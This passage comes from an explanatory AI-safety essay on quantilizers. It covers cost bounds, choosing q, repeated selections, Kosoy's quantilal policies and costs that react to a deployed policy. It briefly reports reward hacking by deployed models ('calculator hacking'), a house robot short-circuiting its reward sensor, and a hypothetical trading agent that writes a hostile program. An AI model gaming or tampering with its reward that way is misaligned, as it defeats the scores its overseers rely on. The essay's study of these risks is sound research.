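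Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. With q = 0.01 and a score that favored this behavior, a designer who relied on the forecast would expect it in at most 0.17% of replies, but the true limit would be 3.5%.

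Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been only about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues think developers can fix many of these differences with better engineering. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A measured rate may therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

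## Stricter selection and repeated choices

Even an accurate estimate of k protects the designers only while the agent's density ratio stays small. The ratio grows when they lower q, and much faster when the agent makes a series of selections instead of one.

### How the guarantee changes with q

Suppose the scores of γ's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k = 0.005. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer's guaranteed value is

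1 − q/2 − k/q

| q | Expected score | Worst expected cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

The threshold equation gives q = 0.1 as the best choice. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.045 to the expected score but 0.45 to the worst expected cost, so the agent guarantees no more than imitation does. Below about q = 0.005, doing nothing guarantees more than acting. Setting q too high never lowers the guarantee below imitation's 0.495, but the guarantee falls without limit as q approaches zero.

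A stricter q also leaves less room for error in k. With these scores, a quantilizer guarantees more than imitation only if k is below q/2, which is 0.05 for q = 0.1 and 0.0005 for q = 0.001. The best choice is q = 0.1 if k is 0.005, so designers who chose it on that estimate could have underestimated k almost tenfold and still guarantee more than imitation. The best choice is q = 0.001 only if k is 0.0000005, which is 10,000 times smaller. Making γ that much safer raises the guaranteed value from 0.90 to 0.999.

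The gain is small because these scores can't exceed 1. If they followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, each halving of q would add about 0.7 to the expected score. The best q would then equal k (0.005), and the guaranteed value would be about 5.3. The best q therefore depends on both k and how much better γ's rarest actions score.

Designers could also set the cut-off by score, for example by keeping every action within 10% of the highest score. This excludes mediocre actions but sets no fixed limit on the density ratio. In the journey example, only the parachute scores within 10% of the top, so the agent would book it every time, a hundred times as often as γ does.

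### When the bound says nothing

If disasters have probability p under γ, a quantilizer's disaster rate is at most p/q. This limit reaches 100% when q = p. With p = 0.001, it is 1% at q = 0.1 and 10% at q = 0.01, but at q = 0.001 every action the agent takes may be a disaster.

The designers can't always avoid a small q, because the cap on the density ratio applies to good actions too. If an action drawn from γ has probability u of scoring as a success, the agent succeeds with probability at most u/q. It can be sure of success only if q is no larger than u, and at q = u the limit on its disaster rate is p/u. If one human plan in a million would succeed and one in a billion would be a disaster, that limit is 0.1%. If disasters are as common as successes, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the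 same objection about ambitious tasks such as curing cancer, since designers can't restrict an agent to likely actions if they want it to do something unlikely.

### A sharper bound from the worst costs

The 1/q bound uses only the average cost under γ. A designer who knows how the costs are distributed can often set a lower limit. Since the agent makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, its expected cost can't exceed the average of the worst fraction q of costs under γ. This tail average is the conditional value at risk of the costs, which *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) calls the superquantile. If no cost is negative, the worst fraction q contributes at most the whole of γ's average cost, so the new limit is never higher than the 1/q bound. The new limit also holds when some costs are negative. In the journey example, the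 worst 20% of costs consists of the parachute, the helicopter and half of the car trips, with an average of 29. The quantilizer's expected cost is also 29, because the costs rise with the scores in this example. The new limit remains 29 if Alice can work on the train, but the 1/q bound then fails.

How much the sharper bound helps depends on the tail of the cost distribution. In the next table, costs under γ follow an exponential distribution whose average and standard deviation are both 1. The middle column uses only those two numbers, adding √(1/q − 1) standard deviations to the average.

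| q | Limit from the average alone | Limit from the average and standard deviation | Average of the worst fraction q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 32.6 | 7.9 |

With costs like these, strict selection is far less dangerous than the 1/q bound suggests. Suppose the scores are again evenly spread and the costs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.005. If the designers know this distribution but not which actions carry which costs, a quantilizer is still the best worst-case policy, provided that each action is rare under γ. The best policies give higher density ratios to higher scores, and any such policy is a random mixture of quantilizers, so it can't guarantee more than the best quantilizer in the mixture. But the best q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the guaranteed value rises from 0.90 to 0.967. Even q = 0.001 guarantees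 0.96 instead of −4. Most of the penalty for strictness in the first table therefore came from not knowing the tail of the cost distribution.

That knowledge is hard to get. If auditors work out the costs of 10,000 actions, the estimate for q = 0.001 depends on only ten of them. Suppose γ also takes one kind of action once in 100,000 times, at a cost of 10,000. This raises γ's average cost by only 0.1 but raises the tail average from about 8 to about 108, and the audit has about a 90% chance of missing it.

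### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with little output?

Selection can also be measured in bits, where q = 2⁻ⁿ is n bits. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), which proposes setting q from evidence about the score's reliability, connects this number to a measure of intelligence by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Her measure depends on the share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent. By this measure, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 over human actions is roughly as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person, though the paper includes a warning against relying on the comparison.

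Some critics go further. They argue that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect optimizer that may output only n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. The argument has two halves:

- **The quantilizer matches the optimizer.** Let γ produce strategies by running random computer programs, so that a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is slightly smaller than that, every action the quantilizer keeps scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
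- **The optimizer matches the quantilizer.** Fix a long pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from γ. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ, and the chance that the first 10 × 2ⁿ entries include none is about one in 22,000. The optimizer can name the best of those entries with about n + 4 bits.

Limiting an AI's output is an old proposal that MIRI had already found unsatisfactory, so these critics consider quantilizers a failure too.

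The first half depends on what γ is. If a humanoid robot draws its movements at random, almost all of them leave it twitching on the floor, and it needs an extremely small q to make coffee. If people steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 that imitates them should outperform them. That is only two bits of selection, enough to choose one of four human attempts, so nearly all of the robot's skill comes from γ.

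The comparison also covers only scores, and equal scores don't imply equal safety. Suppose people deciding whether to launch a missile do so once in a billion times. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 launches at most twice in a billion times. An optimizer with one bit of output launches every time if launching scores higher. If the optimizer must choose from N fresh draws from γ, it is doing best-of-N sampling, so a cost bound also applies to it. The protection comes from γ, and the number of bits only determines how much protection remains. An optimizer might also score higher by getting around its output limit, for instance through a hardware flaw. A program that only draws actions from γ and ranks them doesn't search for ways to do that.

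The critics are right about usefulness when a task needs many bits of selection. If only one human plan in a trillion would succeed, the agent needs about 40 bits, and no realistic safety record for γ could make the cost bound informative.

### When to cut off the top

Under Taylor's assumption, dropping the highest-scoring actions doesn't help, because the adversary moves the cost to the actions that remain. This relies on a unit of error using the same amount of the adversary's budget wherever it falls. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* instead gives the agent a probability distribution over each policy's true value, and the designers assume only that, on average under γ, the true values are not too improbable according to that distribution. Even a small shortfall then uses much of the budget where the agent's estimate is precise, because it is improbable, but the adversary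 can make a policy far worse using little of the budget where the estimate is vague. In some of the essay's toy examples, the best response was to leave out the highest-ranked policies.

In the earlier example, there were ten equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 10, and k = 0.4. If each unit of cost on the top action uses only a tenth of a unit of budget, the guarantee of the quantilizer with q = 0.3 falls from 7.67 to −4.33. The best policy guarantees 6.77 by taking the top action only 3% of the time and dividing the rest equally among the next three. As the top score becomes less reliable, the best policy's probability of taking that action approaches zero.

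Avoiding the highest-scoring actions can also make sense when the designers know how the errors are distributed. The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, calculated the expected true value of an action from its score. In one example, the true values were normally distributed and the typical size of the error varied at random from action to action. A very high score then mostly reflected a large error, so expected true value was highest at moderate scores and fell back toward the average at extreme ones.

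Even so, cutting off the top isn't a good general rule. When the group varied the tails of both distributions, higher scores kept implying higher true value, even at the very top, unless the error's tail was both heavier than the true value's and at least as heavy as an exponential one. When the errors came from three sources with different averages, expected true value rose and fell several times along the ranking, so removing the top 1% would have left other bad regions.

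### Many selections in a row

So far the agent has made one choice. If it makes n choices and quantilizes each separately, the density ratios multiply, and the ratio for the whole sequence can reach

**(1/q)ⁿ**

This multiplication causes the poor behavior in repeated games that MIRI acknowledged. Twenty choices with a mild q of 0.5 can make a sequence about a million times more likely than under γ. A hundred choices from the top 1% can multiply a sequence's probability by 10²⁰⁰.

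Taylor's 2015 post describes two games in which the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and gets that number as its score. In each game, γ picks uniformly. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always picks two numbers of at least 0.875. γ picks such a pair with probability 1/64. If only these pairs are costly, the agent's expected cost is 64 times γ's.

The agent can instead quantilize the pair as a single action. It then picks uniformly among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up one eighth of the possibilities, and its expected cost is only 8 times that of γ. Its average total score is 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate selection and 1 for γ.

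*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests drawing the parts of a plan one by one, each conditional on the parts already drawn. In Taylor's games, the agent would draw the first number *x* from between 0.5 and 1, with higher numbers more likely, and then draw the second uniformly from between 1.5 − *x* and 1. If *x* is close to 1, the ratio is about 4 for the first number and 2 for the second. If *x* is 0.75, the ratio is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The product is always 8. For longer plans, the agent has to know how likely each first step is to lead to a plan in the top fraction, which may be as hard to calculate as the plans themselves.

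If one cap covers a long sequence of choices, the agent can also be only slightly selective. The next table assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the whole sequence has a cap of 100. The agent either divides the cap equally among separate choices or takes the top 1% of whole sequences.

| Choices | q for each separate choice | Average score per choice, separate | Average score per choice, whole sequences |
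|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Imitation averages 0.5. Over a thousand choices, an agent with the same guarantee as a single-choice quantilizer does barely better, because luck and skill average out and even the top 1% of long sequences consist mostly of ordinary choices.

Carey treats each multi-step task, here a game, as one choice among whole policies, so q applies once per game rather than once per move. The 1/q bound therefore holds for a single game, but the 1/q factors still multiply across games if the harm depends on the combination of games.

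### When costs add up

Taylor's way to restore the 1/q bound is to assume that costs are additive, so that the cost of a sequence is the sum of separate costs for each choice:

c(a₁, …, aₙ) = c₁(a₁) + … + cₙ(aₙ)

If no cost is negative and each choice is independent of the others, the agent's expected cost on each choice is at most 1/q times that of γ, and the same bound holds for the total. Independence seems a reasonable assumption for a call center, where each answer affects a different customer. The total grows with the number of calls, as it does for the human staff.

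Taylor's stock-trading example shows how the additive assumption can fail. Every minute, an agent buys or sells one Google share, and γ does each with probability 1/2. Another computer happens to record the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. An agent could choose its trades so that the file contains the source code of a hostile AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely under this agent as under γ, so the additive assumption implies that the agent's expected cost is at most twice that of γ. But γ would produce this exact sequence with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

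Taylor doesn't expect separate quantilization to produce such a program. An agent that selects each trade for profit has no reason to match the code. The example shows a problem with the assumption, under which an agent that did match the code would count as acceptable. More ordinary harms can build up in the same way, as the small reductions in insulin did in the diabetes simulation.

Taylor asked for a condition between the two extremes that would allow separate quantilization but forbid the program. One suggestion is to limit the adversary to cost functions that a learning algorithm can find, and to train the adversary and the agent against each other. This would also avoid drawing 1/q samples for every decision. But it protects only against harms that the learned adversary can recognize, and the adversary may miss a harmful program hidden in a million trades.

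### Kosoy's version for changing situations

Additive costs don't guarantee the 1/q bound when one choice affects the situation in which the agent makes the next. Suppose people have a 0.1% chance per step of entering a dangerous state and a 10% chance per step of leaving it. In the long run, they spend about 1% of their time there. An agent with twice their chance of entering and half their chance of leaving never makes any choice more than twice as likely as they do, but it spends about 3.8% of its time in danger. If all the hidden cost comes from that state, the agent's cost is 3.9 times theirs.

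Kosoy extended quantilization to such problems using finite Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. Rewards and penalties add up over time, with later ones usually counting for less. A reference policy σ replaces γ, and the designers assume its average penalty is at most k.

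Write Z_π(s) for the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s. As in Taylor's game, the adversary can do no better than to put the whole penalty where the ratio is largest, which here means the state that the agent visits most often relative to σ. The guaranteed value is therefore the average reward minus

k × the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

In the example, the largest ratio is 3.9, whether the agent runs for a thousand steps or a million. The ratio doesn't multiply over time because the penalties are added together.

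Kosoy calls a policy with the highest guaranteed value "quantilal" and proved several results about it:

- The agent never needs to remember its past. It can base each choice on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if the weight on later rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step.
- It may need to randomize, unlike an ordinary optimal agent, which can always choose one fixed action in each state.
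- The guaranteed value changes continuously with the model's parameters. For a reference policy that depends only on the state, it also settles to a limit as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.
- With a constant discount factor, the linear program in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* finds such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The quantilal policy is generally not a simple draw from the top fraction of states, because the agent has to pass through other states to reach the highest-scoring ones, and the transition probabilities limit how it can divide its time. The results assume that the designers know those probabilities and that the agent can see which state it is in. Kosoy left unknown and partly hidden environments to future work.

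Whether the method would catch the trading agent depends on how the designers define a state. If a state records only the current share price, the penalties can't represent harm that depends on the whole pattern of trades. If it records every trade so far, the file that contains the hostile program is a separate state that σ almost never reaches, so the adversary can put the entire penalty there. But the model then needs at least 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states could never finish.

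## Costs that react to the policy

An action's hidden cost can depend on the policy that produces it. A trading rule may be profitable while few people know about it and lose money once competitors expect it, even if the agent places the same orders. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* and the other results so far assume that the environment follows the same rules whichever policy the designers choose.

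Write c_P(a) for the hidden cost of action *a* in a world that has adjusted to policy P. The cost bound still holds in such a world. Its proof uses a single cost function, and it makes no difference whether anyone chose that function before or after seeing the policy. An adversary could study the quantilizer Q, pick c_Q in response, and still face the limit

E_Q[c_Q] ≤ E_γ[c_Q]/q

as long as no cost is negative and the adversary moves before the agent draws its action.

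When costs react to the policy, the designers' evidence doesn't support the budget. They know how γ's actions turned out while γ was in use, which gives them E_γ[c_γ]. But the theorem depends on E_γ[c_Q], the average cost γ's actions would have in the world the quantilizer brings about. Nobody can observe that world before deployment. Even 300 million clean samples of γ would only improve the estimate of E_γ[c_γ].

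Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds only to the current state and action. But markets, users and institutions can also respond to their expectations about an agent, sometimes before it acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls such environments policy-dependent.

### A rival who stays out of the record

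Suppose γ picks among 100 actions with equal probability. A rival firm can pay 0.05 to guard one action. If the agent takes that action, the firm gains 1 and the agent loses 1. Under γ, the firm expects to gain only 0.01 from guarding any action, so it guards none, and the recorded cost is zero.

The designers then switch to a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which takes each of the ten top-scoring actions 10% of the time. If the firm knows the ranking, it expects to gain 0.1 by guarding one of the ten. This is more than the 0.05 it has to pay, so it enters. The agent's expected cost is now 0.1, although dividing the recorded cost by q gave an upper bound of zero.

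| | World adjusted to γ | World adjusted to the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of γ's actions | 0 (the record) | 0.01 (what the theorem needs) |
| Average cost of the quantilizer's actions | 0 | 0.1 (what the designers care about) |

The theorem holds here, since 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. The record shows only that the quantilizer would be harmless if the firm kept behaving as it did under γ.

A clean record is especially dangerous if the designers use it to choose q, because when k = 0 the maximin rule is to always take the top action, which makes entry as profitable as possible for the firm. The next table assumes that the scores run from 0.01 to 1 in equal steps.

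| Policy | Reason for choosing it | Expected score | Does the firm enter? | Expected cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top action | Maximin with k = 0, from the record | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.14 | Maximin with k = 0.01, as if the firm always entered | 0.935 | Yes | 0.071 | 0.864 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.21 | The designers know what entry costs the firm | 0.90 | No | 0 | 0.90 |
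| Imitation | Staying with γ | 0.505 | No | 0 | 0.505 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.21 does best because it deters the firm, which has no reason to pay 0.05 when the agent never takes any single action more than 5% of the time. This argument for mild optimization doesn't depend on the cost bound. But the firm responds to how likely an action is, not to how much likelier it has become relative to γ. If γ favored some actions over others, the best way to deter the firm would be to limit each action's probability directly, which a quantilizer based on γ might not do.

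Carey's argument that good teachers remember their own common mistakes, from *When to use quantilization*, doesn't help here either. The people who supplied γ had no such mistake to remember, because the guarded action was harmless when they took it and nobody was guarding it.

### Exploitation, crowding and changed habits

Opponents who exploit a known rule are the closest real counterpart to the firm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which optimizing a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. Quantilizers mainly address extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches unusual cases in which the relationship no longer holds. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody with different goals causes the breakdown.

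In their simplest adversarial model, a regulator's metric equals its goal plus an error. A second party knows the metric and favors situations where the error multiplied by the party's own goal is large. Across all situations, this product can be uncorrelated with the party's goal. Among situations that score well on the metric, the correlation is positive, so the regulator serves the other party by selecting them. An audit of γ's ordinary actions could therefore find nothing wrong, even after the manipulation has begun.

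Incentives can also produce behavior that isn't in the record. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Earlier records would not have included cobra farming because nobody had a reason to do it before the bounty.

Costs can rise without any opponent if many copies of an agent act at once. Wind speed predicts how much power a windmill will produce, but, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, many windmills can change the wind in the area. The same can happen in the journey example from the first section, where γ chooses the helicopter 9% of the time and the quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses it 45% of the time. Suppose the helipad can serve 20% of all travelers, and above that level everyone who flies waits an extra 100 minutes. One traveler who uses the quantilizer has no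 effect on the queue. If all travelers use it, the helicopter's hidden cost rises from 20 to 120, and the quantilizer's average hidden cost rises from 29 to 74, above the limit of 41.5 based on the record. The quantilizer's average true value falls from 42 to −3.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar failure among restaurant-booking agents. Three competing systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get a table while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, although every system is doing well by its own measure. They also cite a real event, the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden stock-market collapse in which automated orders interacted with automated suppliers of liquidity.

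People may also change their habits. Trivedi and colleagues describe junior radiologists who learn from an AI system's annotations and senior ones who lose skills they no longer practice. Both groups then catch fewer of the system's errors. This raises the hidden cost of the same mistaken reading, which was low under γ partly because a colleague would probably notice it.

This can affect even an agent that imitates γ perfectly. Customers who would never try to trick a human clerk may try thousands of tricks on a program, and colleagues may check the program's work less carefully. Designers who update γ from newer human behavior face a related problem, because the agent has already influenced that behavior.

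Manheim (2018) lists further possibilities in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. They include accidental steering, where nobody intends the harm, and input spoofing, where an opponent feeds the agent false information. A spoofing opponent can also influence which actions the agent ranks highest.

### Comparing policies in a world that reacts

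The two-by-two table separates the policy being evaluated from the policy the world has adjusted to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) makes the same separation for models whose predictions affect outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The performative risk of a model θ is its average loss on D(θ), the distribution of cases that results from using θ. Its decoupled risk is its average loss on the distribution that results from using some other model. E_γ[c_Q] is a decoupled quantity, because it is γ's expected cost in a world that has adjusted to the quantilizer.

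Their main contribution is an analysis of retraining, in which designers fit the best model to the current data, deploy it, collect the data it produces and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (the function curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

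If the data respond too strongly to the predictions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. The retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time, although a constant prediction of one half would do better. The rival firm can cause a similar problem. Each time the designers discover which action the firm is guarding and remove it from the pool, the firm moves to another of the ten actions that the agent now prefers. The agent's expected cost stays at 0.1 in each round, even though the designers correct every cost they find.

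A different comparison comes from online learning, where a player chooses an action each round and an adversary sets the losses. Regret measures how much more the player lost than some alternative would have. The usual definition holds the adversary's responses fixed by calculating what another action would have lost in each round, given the player's actual earlier actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this makes little sense if the adversary adapts. Their alternative, policy regret, uses what the player would have lost by taking the other action from the beginning, with the adversary responding to that instead.

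Like the usual definition of regret, the quantilizer bound compares the costs of two policies in the same world, E_Q[c_Q] and E_γ[c_Q]. Designers deciding whether to replace γ need to compare E_Q[c_Q] with E_γ[c_γ], as policy regret does. Suppose customers lose trust in a company once it automates its calls, and every answer then costs 50 units more, whatever it contains. The quantilizer may cost no more than γ would in that world, so it easily satisfies the bound, but the company would have avoided the extra 50 units per answer by keeping its staff.

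Arora and colleagues prove that no player can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. In their proof, *y* is any action that the player chooses in the first round with some probability p above zero. The adversary assigns no loss in that round. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the first action was *y* and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a player who always took some other action would lose nothing. The usual regret is zero because the action in each round doesn't affect that round's loss.

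A quantilizer that takes *y* 10% of the time would lose about 100 units on average over 1,000 rounds. Learning from experience doesn't help, since the only way to find out that *y* is the fatal action is to take it. Trust, reputation and arms races may all react this way, at least for long periods.

### Limiting how strongly costs react

Designers could assume that the world's reaction is small when the change in policy is small. Suppose a reaction can raise γ's average cost by at most L times the share of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. For a quantilizer, this share is 1 − q. The average cost that the theorem needs is then at most k + L(1 − q), which gives

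**E_Q[c_Q] ≤ (k + L(1 − q))/q**

In the earlier example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k = 0.005, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 guaranteed 0.90. If L is 0.05, it guarantees only 0.45, less than imitation's 0.495. The best quantilizer now has q = 0.33 and guarantees 0.72. Two policies can have the same largest density ratio while moving different amounts of probability, so the proof that a quantilizer is optimal no longer applies, and a policy that isn't a quantilizer may do better.

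Being wrong about L has serious consequences, and evidence for L is scarce. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such assumptions are hard to verify and can fail when other agents respond strategically, because their best responses often change abruptly. The rival firm, for example, stays out at q = 0.21 and enters at q = 0.19, although the two policies are almost the same.

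Mandal's main alternative limits how far the environment's transition probabilities can vary across all policies, without requiring them to vary smoothly. A learning algorithm can then get close to a stable mixture of policies, but the remaining gap grows with the permitted variation. Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable when algorithms learn only from what happens under the policies they deploy. A similar assumption for quantilizers would be that reactions can add at most R to γ's average cost, whatever the policy. The limit is then (k + R)/q. For the rival firm, R is 0.01.

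Designers can also model the people who react instead of assuming a general limit. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes performative prediction, which assumes smooth reactions, from models that start with the agents' goals. In the rival example, knowing the firm's goals is much more useful. If the firm gains 1 and pays 0.05, the designers can calculate that it enters when q falls below 0.2, though they can't do this for a rival they haven't thought of.

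### Deploying gradually and measuring again

Another fix is to lower q in small steps and measure the costs after each one. In the rival example, the designers would see no cost until q reached 0.19, when the expected cost would jump to about 0.05. They could then raise q back to 0.21. Going straight to the top action would have cost 1 per decision.

Each step also has its own cost bound. Moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.25 makes no action more than twice as likely, so if the world didn't react any further, the cost would be at most double the cost measured at q = 0.5. This bound starts from a world that has already adjusted to an agent, so it relies less on the old human record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar technique for predictive models, which adds a penalty during retraining to slow change and prevent large jumps.

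The designers have to wait long enough between steps. Arora and colleagues give a precise version of this rule for an adversary who remembers only the last m rounds. The player repeats each action for a batch of more than m rounds and learns only from the batch's average loss. Earlier actions can affect losses in at most the first m rounds of a batch, which is a tenth of the batch if m is 10 and the batch lasts 100 rounds. With suitable batch lengths, policy regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on.

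The method therefore depends on how long reactions take. If customers need six months to change their habits, a six-week trial will mostly measure their old habits. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can update an AI system within days, while laws, skills and social norms take months or years to adjust. A developer could finish a series of quick, careful steps before the first reaction appears.

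Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied games in which the situation changes as the two sides act. Learning in these games can take an impractical number of rounds even if the opponent has a short memory. If the opponent's way of responding also stays the same over time, the difficulty can still grow with the number of policies available, which may be enormous. They show that learning is efficient only after adding a third condition, that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. Many human opponents probably violate at least one of these conditions, since people invent new tactics and sometimes hold grudges.

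The early results of a trial may also look too good. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) models an opponent who repairs the weaknesses that a player's strategies exploit, so a strategy can lose value as the player uses it. Once its value drops below a target, it doesn't rise above the target again while the player keeps using the strategy, though it may if the player switches to something else for a while. The average over the whole trial overstates what a strategy like this is worth at the end.

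A small trial can miss crowding completely. In the helicopter example, no queue forms until about 31% of travelers use the quantilizer, so a trial with 5% of travelers could run for ten years without revealing the problem. Designers therefore have to gradually increase both the number of users and the strictness of selection.

The measurements may eventually settle down. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability in prediction problems, and Mandal shows that the result does not extend fully to agents whose policies also change how one situation leads to the next. But stability is a weaker property than safety. A policy is stable if no other policy would do better in the world as it now is, and that world may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look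 for a stable model converge to the model with the highest performative risk. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier work on agents, which used repeated retraining to find stable policies that were not the best available. Designers who measure again after each step should therefore compare the total cost with γ's original cost, as well as checking that the figures have stopped changing.

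### A budget that already covers reactions

The designers could instead choose a k that is at least E_γ[c_P] for every policy P they might deploy. Both of Taylor's theorems then apply unchanged, because the adversary in her game already chooses the costs after seeing the policy. In the rival example, this budget is 0.01, which gives the quantilizer with q = 0.14. That choice is slightly too strict, because the budget leaves out the firm's cost of entry, but it is far better than the policy the designers would choose based on the clean record.

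Researchers have developed the same idea for predictive models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes how designers can deploy exploratory models, observe the resulting data and estimate how the world reacts to each model. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) allows for errors in that estimate by considering a set of possible reactions close to the estimated one and choosing the model with the lowest worst-case risk. In *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), the set of possible distributions depends on the decision, and robust versions of retraining converge to a stable point under regularity conditions. These guarantees cover only reactions inside the set, so designers still need evidence about how large the set should be.

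The designers can gather some of this evidence while γ is still in use. If they offered to pay the rival firm's 0.05, the firm would enter even against γ, and the average recorded cost would rise from zero to 0.01, which is exactly the budget the theorem requires. Companies do something similar when they pay outsiders to find security flaws. The payment must make attacking γ as attractive as attacking the new agent, and the outsiders must have the same abilities as the real opponents. The method also works only for deliberate exploitation, because payment can't make a profession lose its skills for a test.

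Trivedi and colleagues propose broader tests in which simulated people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to the agent during the evaluation. The scores are meaningful only if these participants adapt strategically and the designers specify what kind of equilibrium they want to measure. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing evaluation meets all of their requirements. They also doubt that prediction alone can solve the problem, because a new kind of agent creates situations that have never occurred, and people may change their behavior again once they learn that someone is predicting it. If Trivedi and colleagues are right, a budget can cover the reactions that designers have thought of or provoked in tests, but a quantilizer has no guarantee against other reactions.

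## Why the guarantee depends on randomizing

The cost bound holds only if the adversary sets the costs before the agent randomly draws its action. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer gains nothing from randomizing because, as Ortega and Lee point out, expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities. A random policy's expected utility is therefore a weighted average of the expected utilities of its possible actions, which can't exceed that of the best action.

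Guaranteed value is not linear, and choosing at random among actions can guarantee more than the average of what each action guarantees alone. In the example with ten equally likely actions, scores from 1 to 10 and k = 0.4, the adversary has 4 units of cost to distribute. If the agent is certain to take action 10, 9 or 8, the adversary puts all 4 units on that action, so the agent guarantees only 6, 5 or 4, an average of 5. If the agent instead picks one of the three at random, it guarantees an expected value of 7.67, because the cost placed on any one of them applies only a third of the time.

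### Corrupt rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two differ in corrupt states, and the agent can't tell which states are corrupt.

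Suppose that at most *j* of the |S| states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach every state and stay there. Suppose also that at least half of all states have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t and stays in it. This agent is a quantilizer whose base distribution γ gives every state equal probability.

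At least (1 − t)|S| states pass the cut-off. In the worst case, *j* of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth at least t. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

t × (1 − j/((1 − t)|S|))

This is highest when t = 1 − √(j/|S|). Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's regret against an agent that knows which states are corrupt. With the best t, the long-run regret per step is at most

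**1 − (1 − √(j/|S|))²**

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Taylor's game gives a slightly lower figure when the observed rewards are spread evenly. The average hidden cost under γ is then at most 0.001, and the best quantilizer has a regret of at most 0.045. The figures differ because Everitt and colleagues count every honest state above the cut-off as worth only t.

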